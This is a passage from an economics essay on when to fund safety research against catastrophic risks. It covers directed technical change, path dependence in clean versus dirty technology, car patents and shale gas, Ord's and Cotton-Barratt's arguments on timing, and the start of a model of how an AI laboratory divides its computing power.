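| Effect of the safety programme | Consumption invention arrives | Safety invention arrives | Cumulative hazard over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | year 10 | year 20 | 0.030 |
| Mostly speeds up safety | year 8 | year 13 | 0.025 |
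| Speeds up both equally | year 5 | year 15 | 0.030 |
| Mostly speeds up the danger | year 5 | year 18 | 0.033 |

A safety programme can be worthwhile even if some of its research leaks into dangerous technology. But a funder would still need to know roughly how large the leakage is, which is hard to measure even afterwards because nobody observes when the dangerous invention would have arrived without the programme.

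Sometimes the dangerous technology has to come first because the protection builds on it. A vaccine against an engineered virus may depend on the same methods that made the virus possible, and slowing the development of those methods would then delay both the threat and the protection. The safest order in the worked example is impossible in such a case, but the interval between the two inventions can still be shortened. If preparation cuts that interval from ten years to two, cumulative hazard over the decade falls from 0.02 to 0.012, and people get the higher consumption just as early.

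## When does early research fix the direction of later research?

In the examples so far, bringing an invention forward changed how long a danger lasted but did not affect what researchers worked on next. In practice, research builds on itself. A field with many past discoveries and a large market attracts more researchers, so a neglected field may stay neglected. Economists call this path dependence. If safety technology works this way, a few years of early funding could redirect decades of later research, and a late start could set safety technology back by far more than the initial delay.

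### What decides where researchers go

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that determine which inventions are most profitable. The price effect favours inventions that make better use of whatever is scarce, because scarce things are expensive. The market-size effect favours inventions that work with whatever is abundant, because the inventor can sell to more users. Air conditioners illustrate the price effect. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999) found that innovation made air conditioners cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable, and more energy-efficient after oil prices rose.

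Which force is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily users switch between two products. If σ is 3, a 1% rise in the price of one product relative to the other reduces its relative use by about 3%. Two products are substitutes if σ is above 1, like electricity from coal and from solar panels, and complements if σ is below 1, like cars and tyres. Making one of two complements cheaper does little to replace the other.

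Existing knowledge is a third force. The same percentage improvement produces a better machine when the original machine is more advanced, so the researcher can earn more from it.

### Why the market drifts towards disaster

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) combines all three forces in a model of pollution and growth. The economy makes its final product from a clean input and a dirty input, such as energy from non-fossil and fossil sources. Workers produce each input with specialised machines. In every period, each scientist chooses to work on clean or dirty machines. A successful scientist improves a machine by a fixed percentage and holds a patent on it for one period.

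Dirty production damages the environment. The environment also repairs itself, but more slowly the more damaged it is. If environmental quality reaches zero, it never recovers and welfare becomes infinitely bad. This disaster happens when damage crosses a known threshold, whereas the catastrophes in the earlier models have some chance of happening every year.

If scientists are equally likely to succeed in either sector, then

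profit from clean research / profit from dirty research = (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) · (L_c/L_d) · (A_c/A_d).

The first term is the price effect, the second is the market-size effect and the third is the effect of existing knowledge. Here p is the price of each input, L is the number of workers who produce it and A is the average quality of their machines. The share of income that goes to machines is α, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third. The table applies their formulas to a case where clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, leaving out a small correction for improvements made in the current period:

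| Elasticity σ | Price effect | Market-size effect | Effect of existing knowledge | Profit from clean research relative to dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.26 | 0.5 | 1.26 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.5 | 0.016 |

The price effect and the effect of existing knowledge cancel out, so the direction of research depends on which sector has the larger market. When the inputs are substitutes, buyers prefer the cheaper one, so the more advanced technology has the larger market. Dirty research pays two and a half times as much as clean research when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 3, and 64 times as much when σ is 10.

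Because dirty technology starts ahead, every scientist works on it. This widens its lead over clean technology, which makes dirty research even more profitable in the next period. Clean technology never improves, dirty production grows without limit, and the environment eventually collapses.

When clean and dirty inputs are complements, research shifts toward the less advanced sector instead. That sector limits production, so research on it is more profitable, and scientists work on clean technology until it catches up. This doesn't prevent the disaster, because growth then requires more of both inputs and dirty production still rises without limit.

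### When a temporary subsidy is enough

If the government subsidises clean research heavily enough to attract every scientist, only clean machines improve. When clean and dirty inputs are substitutes, clean research eventually becomes more profitable than dirty research even without the subsidy. The government can then end the subsidy without scientists going back.

This may not be enough to save the environment, because better clean machines affect dirty production in two ways. They draw workers away from the dirty sector, but they also make the dirty input relatively scarce and expensive, which encourages people to produce it. The first effect wins only if σ is above 1/(1 − α), or 1.5 when α is one third. The model's formulas, with technology in the active sector improving by 2% a year, give these long-run results:

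| Elasticity σ | Research after the subsidy ends | Dirty production in the long run | What prevents disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | both sectors | grows by 1% a year | ending economic growth |
| 1.2 | clean | grows by 0.4% a year | permanent policy |
| 3 | clean | falls by 2% a year | temporary subsidy |
| 10 | clean | falls by 11% a year | temporary subsidy |

Even in the last two cases, the environment has to start in good enough condition to survive the dirty production that continues during the transition.

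Acemoglu and colleagues connect these cases with three positions in the climate debate. They associate limited, gradual measures with the economist William Nordhaus, permanent and costly ones with Nicholas Stern, and an end to growth with Greenpeace. Their own model supports strong measures that begin at once and later become unnecessary, if clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes. They consider close substitution the realistic case for energy, at least once people can store and transport renewable power efficiently, but they don't estimate σ.

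A temporary subsidy can prevent disaster only if researchers can change direction. If scientists divided themselves randomly between the clean and dirty sectors, clean technology would improve even without a subsidy and the disaster would come later. But a temporary subsidy would have no lasting effect, and preventing disaster would require an ever-rising tax on dirty production.

### What a delay costs

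If clean technology starts half as good as dirty technology and improves by 2% a year, it needs a subsidy for about 35 years to catch up. If the government waits ten years, dirty technology improves by 22% in the meantime, so the subsidy has to last 45 years, and clean technology catches up in year 55 instead of year 35. Each year of delay therefore postpones catching up by two years. The initial subsidy also has to be larger. With σ at 3, it must multiply the profits from clean research by about 3.3, compared with 2.5 if the policy starts immediately.

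Growth is slow during the catch-up because scientists are improving machines that few people use yet. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this slowdown by how long output takes to grow as much as it would have in one five-year period of dirty research. With σ at 3, their formula gives about 12 years if dirty technology is twice as good and about 24 years if it is four times as good. With σ at 10, these figures rise to about 34 and 70 years, because the inputs replace each other more easily and improving the one that is behind therefore brings less gain.

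They also calculate the cost of delay in a numerical example based on world energy use between 2002 and 2006, in which disaster means 6°C of warming. The table shows what permanent percentage cut in consumption would be as bad as each delay:

| Delay | σ = 10, discount rate 0.1% | σ = 10, discount rate 1.5% | σ = 3, discount rate 0.1% | σ = 3, discount rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.04 |
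| 20 years | 13.37 | 0.73 | 3.88 | 0.10 |
| 30 years | 16.49 | 0.79 | 5.52 | 0.20 |

Path dependence makes delay expensive only for people who care about the distant future. A ten-year delay costs between 2.3% and 8.5% of consumption at a discount rate of 0.1%, but less than 1% at a rate of 1.5%. The figures in the last column are especially low because the best policy in that case doesn't move scientists into clean research until around year 50, while in the other cases it moves them immediately.

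The planner in the last column also lets temperatures rise for about 300 years, to a maximum fairly close to the disaster level. This is tolerable only because the planner knows exactly where the threshold is. In a model with a hazard rate, centuries near the disaster level would add greatly to cumulative risk, so the loss from delay would probably be larger than the table shows.

### Why a tax and a subsidy work better together

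The unregulated market in this model has two problems that affect the environment. Dirty producers don't pay for the damage they cause, which calls for a carbon tax, and scientists earn nothing from later discoveries that build on their own, which calls for a research subsidy. A third problem, that patent holders charge too much for their machines, needs a separate subsidy.

A tax can also redirect research, because it shrinks the market for dirty machines. But a tax that must both reduce pollution and redirect research has to be much higher than one paired with a research subsidy. With σ at 10 and a discount rate of 1.5%, the initial tax has to be 40 times as high. Such a tax sharply cuts production and consumption in the early years, before clean technology is good enough to replace dirty technology.

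| | σ = 10, discount rate 0.1% | σ = 10, discount rate 1.5% | σ = 3, discount rate 0.1% | σ = 3, discount rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of using only a tax, % of consumption | 1.02 | 1.66 | 1.92 | 3.15 |

Acemoglu and colleagues say that leaving out the subsidy typically does less harm than delay, but their figures show this only at the lower discount rate. At 1.5%, leaving it out does more harm than waiting 30 years to act.

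A research subsidy without a tax can redirect research toward clean technology, but it does little about the damage from dirty production while clean technology catches up. For catastrophic risk, the equivalent of the tax would be a charge or restriction on dangerous activities.

### Evidence from car patents

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) look for both effects in the car industry. They count patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty. To focus on valuable inventions, they use only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States. Their data cover 80 countries over several decades.

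Aghion and colleagues use fuel prices as a proxy for a carbon tax. Fuel prices differ between countries, mostly because of taxes. General Motors depends more on American buyers and Toyota on Japanese ones, so a tax change in one country affects some car makers more than others. This lets them separate the effect of fuel prices from worldwide trends that affect every firm.

Firms facing higher fuel prices produce more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones. Firms with more clean patents go on to produce more of them, and the same is true of dirty patents. A firm is also more likely to work on clean cars if its inventors live in countries where other firms are already doing so.

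In the team's estimates from 2015, which cover 3,412 firms and individual inventors, a 10% rise in fuel prices goes with about 9% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. A 10% larger stock of a firm's own clean patents goes with about 3% more new clean patents, and a 10% larger dirty stock with about 5% more new dirty ones. A larger dirty stock also goes with slightly more clean patents, so experience with dirty engines is of some use for clean cars.

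Path dependence in the car data is weaker than the 2012 model assumes. In that model, doubling a technology's quality doubles the size of each later improvement. In the car data, doubling all the relevant patents, both a firm's own and its neighbours', raises new patents of the same kind by roughly half. This would correspond to φ of about 0.6 instead of 1 in Jones's idea production function, though patents are only a rough measure of ideas. With φ at 0.6 and σ at 3, dirty research would pay about 1.9 times as much as clean research in the earlier example, instead of 2.5 times. With the same φ and σ below 1.6, clean research would pay more, and the backward technology would catch up without help.

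*Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, a review by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), also finds ample evidence that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices. It is harder to establish how long the effect of past research lasts, because distinguishing a ten-year effect from a fifty-year one takes many years of data.

### Shale gas

An invention can make the world safer at first and more dangerous later by changing what researchers work on. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024) argue in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* that American shale gas has had this effect. New drilling methods raised total US gas production by 50% between 2007 and 2018. Gas emits much less carbon than coal, so emissions from electricity fell as power stations switched from coal to gas.

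Research on renewable energy fell too. Renewables' share of American patent applications dropped from 1.9% in 2009 to 0.8% in 2016. Over the same period, yearly applications by American inventors for green electricity patents, which include nuclear power and biofuels, fell from 2,955 to 860. Cheap gas competes with wind and solar power as well as with coal, so it reduces the market for better turbines and panels.

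The timing doesn't prove that gas caused the whole decline. Renewable patents fell relative to fossil-fuel patents in France and Germany at about the same time, although neither country extracts shale gas. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that European inventors sell worldwide and that Europe's own gas market also changed. To isolate the role of prices, they also compare gas prices and patents across 32 countries from 1978 to 2016. Their patent count excludes energy storage and electricity grids, so it doesn't cover all the research that renewables depend on.

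To estimate the long-run effect, they fit a model with coal, gas and clean energy to data on American power stations:

| Effect of the shale gas boom | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Carbon emitted per unit of electricity, short run | 11.5% lower |
| Emissions from electricity, short run | about 4.5% lower |
| Emissions from electricity in 2100 | about 30–35% higher |
| Overall welfare | equivalent to losing 1.5% of consumption every year |

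If American policy had stayed as it was between 2006 and 2020, the boom would have caught the country in a "fossil-fuel trap", in which research never turns to clean energy and emissions never fall to zero. If the subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act are permanent, the country escapes the trap but moves to clean energy much later than it would have without the boom, and the welfare loss shrinks to about 0.4%.

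The short-run fall in emissions has been observed, or nearly so, but the increase by 2100 is a projection that depends on how strongly research responds to prices over most of a century. In the model, with higher carbon taxes and larger subsidies for clean research, the same boom would have raised welfare considerably instead of doing harm.

The hazard rate over the next few years can be a poor guide to cumulative catastrophic risk. A somewhat safer version of a dangerous technology lowers the hazard rate as soon as people adopt it. But if it also removes the market for a much safer alternative, civilisation may remain in moderate danger for much longer.

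### Safer designs and safeguards

The climate model applies most directly to safer designs, such as solar power, which compete with a dangerous technology for users. By contrast, people use safeguards, such as locks on nuclear weapons, alongside the dangerous technology. As the dangerous technology grows, it takes users away from safer designs but can increase the need for safeguards.

In the 2012 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues briefly consider a version of their model that is closer to the case of safeguards. It has only one kind of machine, and scientists can make it either more productive or less polluting. The market still leads to disaster, and subsidies for cleaner machines can still prevent it. But the subsidies have to be permanent, and they slow long-run growth. Pollution control never replaces the dirty machine, so making machines more productive remains attractive however much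 pollution control has improved.

An example with two ten-year steps shows what this means for early support. A dangerous design starts with a quality of 100 and a safer one with 90. Users buy the design with the higher quality, regardless of the danger. Researchers add 20 points per decade to the design they work on, and without support they work on the one in use. The hazard rate is 0.1% a year while people use the dangerous design and 0.05% once they switch to the safer one.

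If a funder supports the safer design in the first decade, that design reaches 110 and overtakes the dangerous one. From then on, researchers improve it without support. If the funder waits until the second decade, the dangerous design has already reached 120. A decade of support then raises the safer design from 90 to only 110, so it needs another decade of support.

Suppose instead that the funder can pay for a safeguard that takes a decade to develop and lowers the hazard rate by the same amount. It works equally well whether the dangerous design has a quality of 100 or 120. Waiting therefore delays the protection by ten years but doesn't make the safeguard harder to develop.

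| Type of technology | When support starts | Decades of support needed | Cumulative hazard over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer design | now | 1 | 0.025 |
| Safer design | in ten years | 2 | 0.035 |
| Safer design | never | none | 0.040 |
| Safeguard | now | 1 | 0.025 |
| Safeguard | in ten years | 1 | 0.030 |
| Safeguard, users begin to pay in ten years | never | none | 0.030 |
| Safeguard, nobody pays | never | none | 0.040 |

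Delaying the safer design by ten years adds twice as much risk as delaying the safeguard by ten years, and it doubles the support required. A funder with money for only one project should start with the safer design and switch to the safeguard in the second decade. This advice would change if the danger in the first decade were too high to delay the safeguard, or if the safer design were too far behind to catch up with one decade of support.

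The value of early support for a safeguard depends on what would happen without it. As a technology becomes more dangerous, the people it threatens have more reason to pay for protection. If they start paying in ten years, early support removes only 0.005 from cumulative hazard. The planner in Jones's and Aschenbrenner's two-sector models responds to growing danger in this way, so neglecting safety makes later safety research more attractive, whereas in the climate model neglecting clean technology makes later clean research less attractive.

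Growing danger creates demand for safeguards only if somebody has a reason to pay for them. The 2012 paper gives the example of geoengineering. Methods that helped the whole planet recover from pollution would benefit everyone, including those who contributed nothing, so nobody would research them in an unregulated market. Much protection against catastrophe also benefits people who don't pay for it. Without public funding, such a safeguard can remain undeveloped for as long as a safer design that has fallen behind, although starting late doesn't make it harder for the safeguard to catch up.

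Safeguards can also make safer designs harder to introduce. In their study of cars, Aghion and colleagues discuss "grey" innovations, which make petrol engines more efficient. Such an engine burns less fuel per kilometre but makes petrol cars more attractive, so total emissions may rise or fall. In the two-step example, suppose the safeguard makes the dangerous design worth another 15 points to users, perhaps because regulators relax their restrictions on it. The safer design then has to beat 115 instead of 100, and it needs two decades of support instead of one even if the funder starts immediately. If the safeguard doubled use of the dangerous design, and the hazard rose in proportion, its benefit would disappear.

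Some dangers remain after people adopt a safer technology. Replacing coal with solar power works because coal does no further harm once people stop burning it. A method for making a pathogen stays dangerous after legitimate laboratories have adopted something better, since anyone who wants to cause harm can still use the old one. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if dirty production needs a resource that is running out, its rising price can push research towards clean technology without any policy. Scarcity cannot help in the same way with pathogens, because the instructions for making them do not run out. A safer method can reduce accidents, but protection from deliberate misuse has to come from safeguards.

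## Is it better to do safety research early or to wait?

If a safeguard takes the same effort to develop whenever work on it begins, delay only leaves people unprotected for longer. But the effort required usually changes. Later researchers may understand the danger better, have better tools and belong to a richer society, so they may get more protection for the same effort. Waiting lowers risk if this gain outweighs the danger people face in the meantime.

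### What safety knowledge is worth

Let X(t) be the cumulative risk that still lies ahead at date t:

X(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ δ(u) du.

Suppose that researchers discover something at date t that multiplies the hazard rate at every later date by e^(−k). The number k measures how much they have learned. A k of 0.69 halves the later hazard, and a k of 0.105 cuts it by 10%. Remaining risk falls from X(t) to e^(−k) · X(t), so for small k the discovery saves

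(1 − e^(−k)) · X(t) ≈ k · X(t).

Safety knowledge can't undo risks that people have already run, so one unit of lasting knowledge is worth the hazard that remains, and its value falls each year by that year's hazard. Gan (2026) proves this in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* for an AI laboratory that has to divide its computing power among several uses, but the reasoning applies to any danger.

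The rule assumes that the discovery lowers all later hazard by the same proportion. The value of a safeguard against a single danger is limited by the hazard that remains from that danger. The rule also assumes that people don't respond to the discovery by cutting back on other protection.

If research becomes more productive over time, waiting another year averts more risk as long as productivity grows by a larger percentage than remaining risk falls. Remaining risk falls at a rate of δ(t)/X(t).

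### A danger that lasts fifty years

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for 50 years and zero after that, which gives a cumulative risk of 0.05. A project that permanently cuts the hazard rate by 10% lowers cumulative risk by 0.005 if researchers finish it now, but by only 0.0025 if they finish it in year 25, because half of the danger has already passed. To match the early project, the later one would have to cut the hazard rate by 20%, so waiting lowers total risk only if the work becomes more than twice as productive.

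| When the project finishes | Remaining risk, in points | Saving from a 10% cut | Productivity needed to match finishing now | Yearly growth in productivity that justifies waiting longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| now | 5.0 | 0.50 | 1 | above 2% |
| year 10 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 1.25 times | above 2.5% |
| year 25 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2 times | above 4% |
| year 40 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 5 times | above 10% |
| year 45 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 times | above 20% |

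The last column rises because each further year of waiting uses up a larger share of the remaining danger. If productivity grows by 2% a year or less, the best time to do the project is now. If it grows steadily by 4% a year, the best time is year 25, when the project would cut the hazard rate by about 27% and save 0.68 points.

The result depends on when the danger comes. If the hazard rate were zero for 25 years and then 0.2% a year for the next 25, total risk would still be 5 points, but waiting until year 25 would not reduce the benefit of the research, so any improvement in productivity would justify the wait. Waiting is also easier to justify if the danger lasts for centuries. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 simulation, more than nine-tenths of the risk comes after the first 25 years, so research that yields lasting safety discoveries would have to become only about 9% more productive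 over those years to justify waiting.

### Fading knowledge and discounting

Safety knowledge may not last. A test for dangerous behaviour in one generation of machines may reveal little about the next, and a vaccine can stop working when a virus changes. If the protection from a discovery fades by a fraction d each year, early work loses part of its advantage, because much of its effect has gone by the later years. In the 50-year example, the later project then has to be

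1 + e^(−25d)

times as productive to justify waiting until year 25. With no fading this is 2. As fading gets faster it approaches 1, because the early and late projects each protect only the few years after they finish.

Safety knowledge may also lose value as technology changes rather than as time passes. In one version of Gan's model, it loses value only as AI becomes more capable, so it keeps its value if AI development stops.

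Discounting can favour either early work or waiting. A planner who discounts the future at 2% a year cares more about the hazard over the next 25 years than over the following 25, which favours early work. But the planner also gives less weight to later costs, which favours waiting. When the planner discounts both costs and benefits, the second effect is larger, so the gain in productivity needed to justify waiting falls below 2.

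Growing wealth lowers the requirement further. If consumption and wages both grow by 2% a year and the curvature of utility, γ, is 1.5, paying for a year of a researcher's work reduces welfare by about 22% less in year 25 than it does now. This is because each unit of consumption matters less by then, which more than offsets the researcher's higher pay.

| Assumptions | Productivity that justifies waiting until year 25 |
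|---|---|
| Lasting knowledge, no discounting | 2.00 times |
| Knowledge fades by 2% a year | 1.61 times |
| Knowledge fades by 5% a year | 1.29 times |
| Knowledge fades by 10% a year | 1.08 times |
| 2% discount rate on benefits only | 2.65 times |
| 2% discount rate on benefits and costs | 1.61 times |
| The same, with consumption and wages growing by 2% a year | 1.25 times |
| The same, with knowledge also fading by 2% a year | 1.07 times |

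These figures hold the value of civilisation's future constant. If that value grew as people became richer, the requirement in the last two rows would be slightly lower.

The first four rows apply to someone who cares only about survival, and the last four to a planner who also cares about consumption. They could agree about the danger and how quickly research will improve, yet disagree about when to start. For example, if productivity rose by 50% over 25 years, the planner in the second-to-last row would wait, while someone who cared only about survival would start immediately.

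### Saving resources for later

Waiting helps only if people can use the saved resources later. A researcher can't save this year's working time for next year, but a funder who doesn't hire that researcher can invest the money.

In the basic 50-year example, a fund that cares only about survival should wait until year 25 if its money will then pay for more than twice as much research. This requires a return about 2.8 percentage points a year higher than the growth in researchers' pay. A fund that earns 5% while pay rises by 2% would just pass this threshold, even if research became no more productive.

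Growth in money from other donors is a reason to spend early. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which argues for spending more now, estimates that funding in the effective altruism movement grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, to around $46 billion. At that rate, funding doubles about every 2.2 years. If most of the growth comes from new donors, a funder who waits will be one of many, and the best projects may already have money. Savings can also be lost. The paper lists the FTX Foundation among the movement's funders, and the FTX exchange went bankrupt in November 2022.

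### Nearsightedness and the case for waiting

The philosopher Toby Ord examines these choices in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay published by the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group. His main argument for waiting is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help.

Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI wasn't the most important danger, or that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem. Mainstream researchers might have done the same work anyway, or regulation might have mattered more than technical research. In each case, she could have achieved more by waiting until she had a better idea of what to do. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth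 of the expected value of the same work done later, partly because later researchers will have better tools.

In the 50-year example, a tenfold gain in productivity would justify waiting until year 45. But Ord is concerned with dangers that lie mostly in the future, where delay does much less harm. He thinks there may well be more existential risk in the 22nd century than in the 21st. For AI, he relies on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among a group of leading researchers. He concludes that most of the risk from AI was then 25 to 35 years away. The best choice under his argument changes as the danger gets closer, because the threat becomes easier to see and less time remains to use what people learn by waiting. The survey's two dates are now 14 and 24 years away.

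One of Ord's reasons for waiting, that others may do the work later anyway, is weaker for a danger that already exists. Suppose other researchers would make the same discovery in year 25 of the 50-year example. An early project then saves 0.25 points instead of 0.5, because it adds protection only for the first 25 years. A project that finishes in year 25 saves nothing, so expecting others to do the work reduces the value of late research by a larger proportion than the value of early research.

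### What to do first

Ord describes several kinds of work that are worth more when done early. Most of them increase the amount or quality of later research instead of reducing risk directly.

Work that sets a field's course is better done early, because mistakes get harder to correct as the field grows. For example, people might be training many specialists in one danger when they need researchers who can move between several. It also helps to build skills and organisations early, since a degree or a better-run institute improves all the work that follows. Political influence and money are useful early too, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter.

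Growth can have the largest effect. Ord estimates that invested money might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, while an hour spent recruiting people to a young movement might produce a hundred hours of later work. He expects such growth to level off once the people who are easiest to interest have joined. Growing too fast could also dilute a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. He thinks it quite plausible that early work on growth or direction is ten times as valuable as the same work done later.

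Some research also has to happen in sequence. A deep problem may need several stages, each of which depends on the one before, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord calls this serial depth. He is less sure of this argument than of his others, because examples from business suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most.

Jones's idea production function, in which R researchers produce R^λ new ideas a year, can be used to estimate roughly how much crowding reduces output, even when research has no fixed stages. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that past discoveries don't affect new ones. A funder who can pay for 100 researcher-years gets 10 units of new ideas by hiring 100 people for one year, but about 45 units by hiring five people for 20 years. If λ is 1, the two plans produce the same amount. So a crash programme can be wasteful even if it pays for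 as many researcher-years as a slower one.

Ord accepts that some direct research should start early. It can show whether a danger is credible, give a new field academic respectability and keep supporters interested. He values it mainly for these indirect effects. A reader of the essay argues that the direct value matters too, because somebody eventually has to do the research and trying things out shows which approaches are promising. The reader also points out that a movement may disband or its members may lose interest before the best time to act. These objections fit Ord's framework, but they weaken the case for a long period of preparation with little research.

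### When the danger may arrive soon

Uncertainty about when a danger will arrive is another argument for early research. In the 50-year example, everyone knows the hazard rate, but with a new technology, people may not know whether they will need a solution in ten years or in fifty. If they need it in ten, research planned to start in year 20 will come too late.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, builds two simple models of this problem, with AI safety as his main example. He compares the value of a little extra work aimed at the case where roughly human-level AI arrives soon (within 20 years of his writing) and the case where it arrives later (in 20 to 70 years).

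His central assumption is that when a problem might take ten researcher-years or ten thousand, each doubling of the total effort should add about the same amount to the chance of solving it. If x is the total work, the chance of success then rises with the logarithm of x, and an extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/x. If researchers will put ten times as much work into the later problem before its deadline as into the earlier one, an extra unit of work on the earlier problem adds ten times as much to the chance of solving it.

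In the first model, extra work today doesn't change how much work other people do. The value of work on the soon problem relative to the later one is

(p_S/p_L) · (n_S/n_L) · (r_L/r_S).

Here p is the chance of facing each problem, n is how relevant today's work on it will turn out to be, and r is the total work it will receive before its deadline. The term n accounts for what Ord calls nearsightedness, since it is easier to see what would help with AI that will arrive soon.

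The second model makes the opposite assumption about other people's work. Effort on each problem grows exponentially, and work attracts more work, so anyone who raises the total done so far by 1% also makes it 1% larger at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whatever the deadline. The ratio of values becomes

(p_S/p_L) · (h_L/h_S),

where h is the amount of work that people have already done on each problem.

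Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these terms from researchers at his institute:

| Term | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of soon relative to later, p_S/p_L | 8 | 0.17–1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, n_S/n_L | 5 | 0.5–3 | 1.5 |
| Total work on later relative to soon, r_L/r_S | 5 | 1.4–30 | 10 |
| Past work on later relative to soon, h_L/h_S | 5 | 1–10 | 3 |

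With the median estimates, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so work on the soon problem is more than three times as valuable as work on the later problem, even though AI is more than four times as likely to come later. The second model gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt considers both models unrealistic and expects the truth to lie between them. He concludes that the two kinds of work have broadly similar value, and that people may be putting too little into the soon case. The estimates can't support much more than this, because in the first model combining the lowest ones gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153.

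He also warns that a lot depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the value of an extra unit of work fell only with the square root of the total, the factor of 10 would become about 3.2 and the first model would give a ratio of almost exactly 1. The square-root assumption would be reasonable for a problem whose difficulty people roughly know, but less so for one that nobody knows how to solve.

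These results explain a disagreement among readers of Ord's essay. One argues that early researchers matter more because they do a larger share of the total work. Another replies that early researchers take the easiest problems and leave harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects cancel out. The reply is right if all the researchers finish before anyone needs the results, but not if the danger comes first, because the later researchers then never contribute.

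The most useful work also depends on how soon AI arrives. Recruiting students may do more good than solving a technical problem today if AI is decades away, but the students will not finish their training in time if it comes soon. In that case, researchers may have to guess what kind of AI they will face so that they can solve at least some cases. Cotton-Barratt therefore suggests a portfolio of separate efforts. In the later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord also argues that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world should affect how people divide their work.

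Fear of looking foolish may also lead people to neglect the case where the danger comes soon. If a danger has a 1% chance of arriving within 20 years, 99 times out of 100 the people who prepared for it will seem to have wasted their careers, even if they were right to prepare. Cotton-Barratt thinks this fear probably outweighs people's natural preference for close and concrete problems.

### Why the growth models wait

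In Jones's and Aschenbrenner's models, scientists move into safety over decades or centuries, because growth changes the planner's priorities slowly. If γ is 1.5 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the value of a life relative to consumption rises by only about 1% a year once people are rich, and in Jones's model falling mortality partly offsets this. Crowding also discourages a sudden switch if λ is below 1, because the first few scientists in either sector are the most productive.

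In Aschenbrenner (2020), society could fund more safety research but doesn't value the results enough to do so. The planner also discounts away most of the benefit of lasting knowledge when danger persists for a long time. If the hazard rate were 0.1% a year for 500 years, a lasting 10% cut in that rate would reduce cumulative risk by 5 percentage points. At a 2% discount rate, the planner would value this the same as an immediate reduction of 0.5 points. A donor who cared only about survival would want much of the research done sooner.

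The models also leave out several of the reasons for starting early or waiting:

| Reason | Favours | Treatment in Jones's and Aschenbrenner's models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge protects against all later danger | early | included, with later benefits discounted |
| A richer society gives up less welfare | waiting | included |
| Researchers working at once get in one another's way | spreading work out | included if λ is below 1 |
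| People learn which threats matter | waiting | left out, because the planner knows the hazard formula |
| General technology provides better research tools | waiting | left out, because safety research builds only on safety ideas |
| Old results become obsolete | waiting | left out, because ideas last for ever |
| Invested money earns a return | waiting | left out, because there is no capital to save |
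| Nobody knows when a solution will be needed | early | left out |
| Researchers need years of training | early | left out |

Most of the missing reasons favour waiting, so adding them would not necessarily make the planner act sooner. But the last one, the time it takes to train researchers, limits how long the planner can sensibly wait. In these models, a factory worker can become a productive safety scientist immediately, so the planner loses nothing by keeping the field small until the danger grows. If training takes ten years, a planner who wants a thousand experienced researchers in year 25 has to start training them by year 15, and needs some experienced researchers by then to teach them.

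## What do models of AI development say about the timing of safety research?

In the growth models, a planner moves people into safety work over decades or centuries. A company developing advanced AI may have to make a similar choice within months, and its scarcest resource is computing power. It can use the same chips to train a stronger model, test ways of controlling it or answer customers' questions.

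### One laboratory and three uses for its chips

Gan models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. His scenario begins when AI can take over programmers' work and ends when an AI outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The laboratory puts 50% of its compute into capability research, which makes AI more powerful, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

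Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. The hazard rate is

δ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−B).

Here h(F) is state risk per month at each level of capability, k(F) is transition risk per unit of capability gained, and Ḟ is the speed of progress. The stock of safety knowledge, B, lowers both kinds of risk by the same proportion.

Safety knowledge grows each month by

Ḃ = σ · [½ + ½ · √(s/5%)],

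where s is the share of compute that goes to safety research and σ is the productivity of that research. Half of the learning at the usual 5% share needs no dedicated compute, because the laboratory also learns from watching models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Quadrupling the share to 20% makes knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast.

Stronger models are better at research, and by the end of the period capability research is ten times as productive for the same compute. Under Gan's formulas, the laboratory therefore takes 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and three months to cover the second. He assumes that three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the second half, so the laboratory has 15 months to prepare before the most dangerous three.

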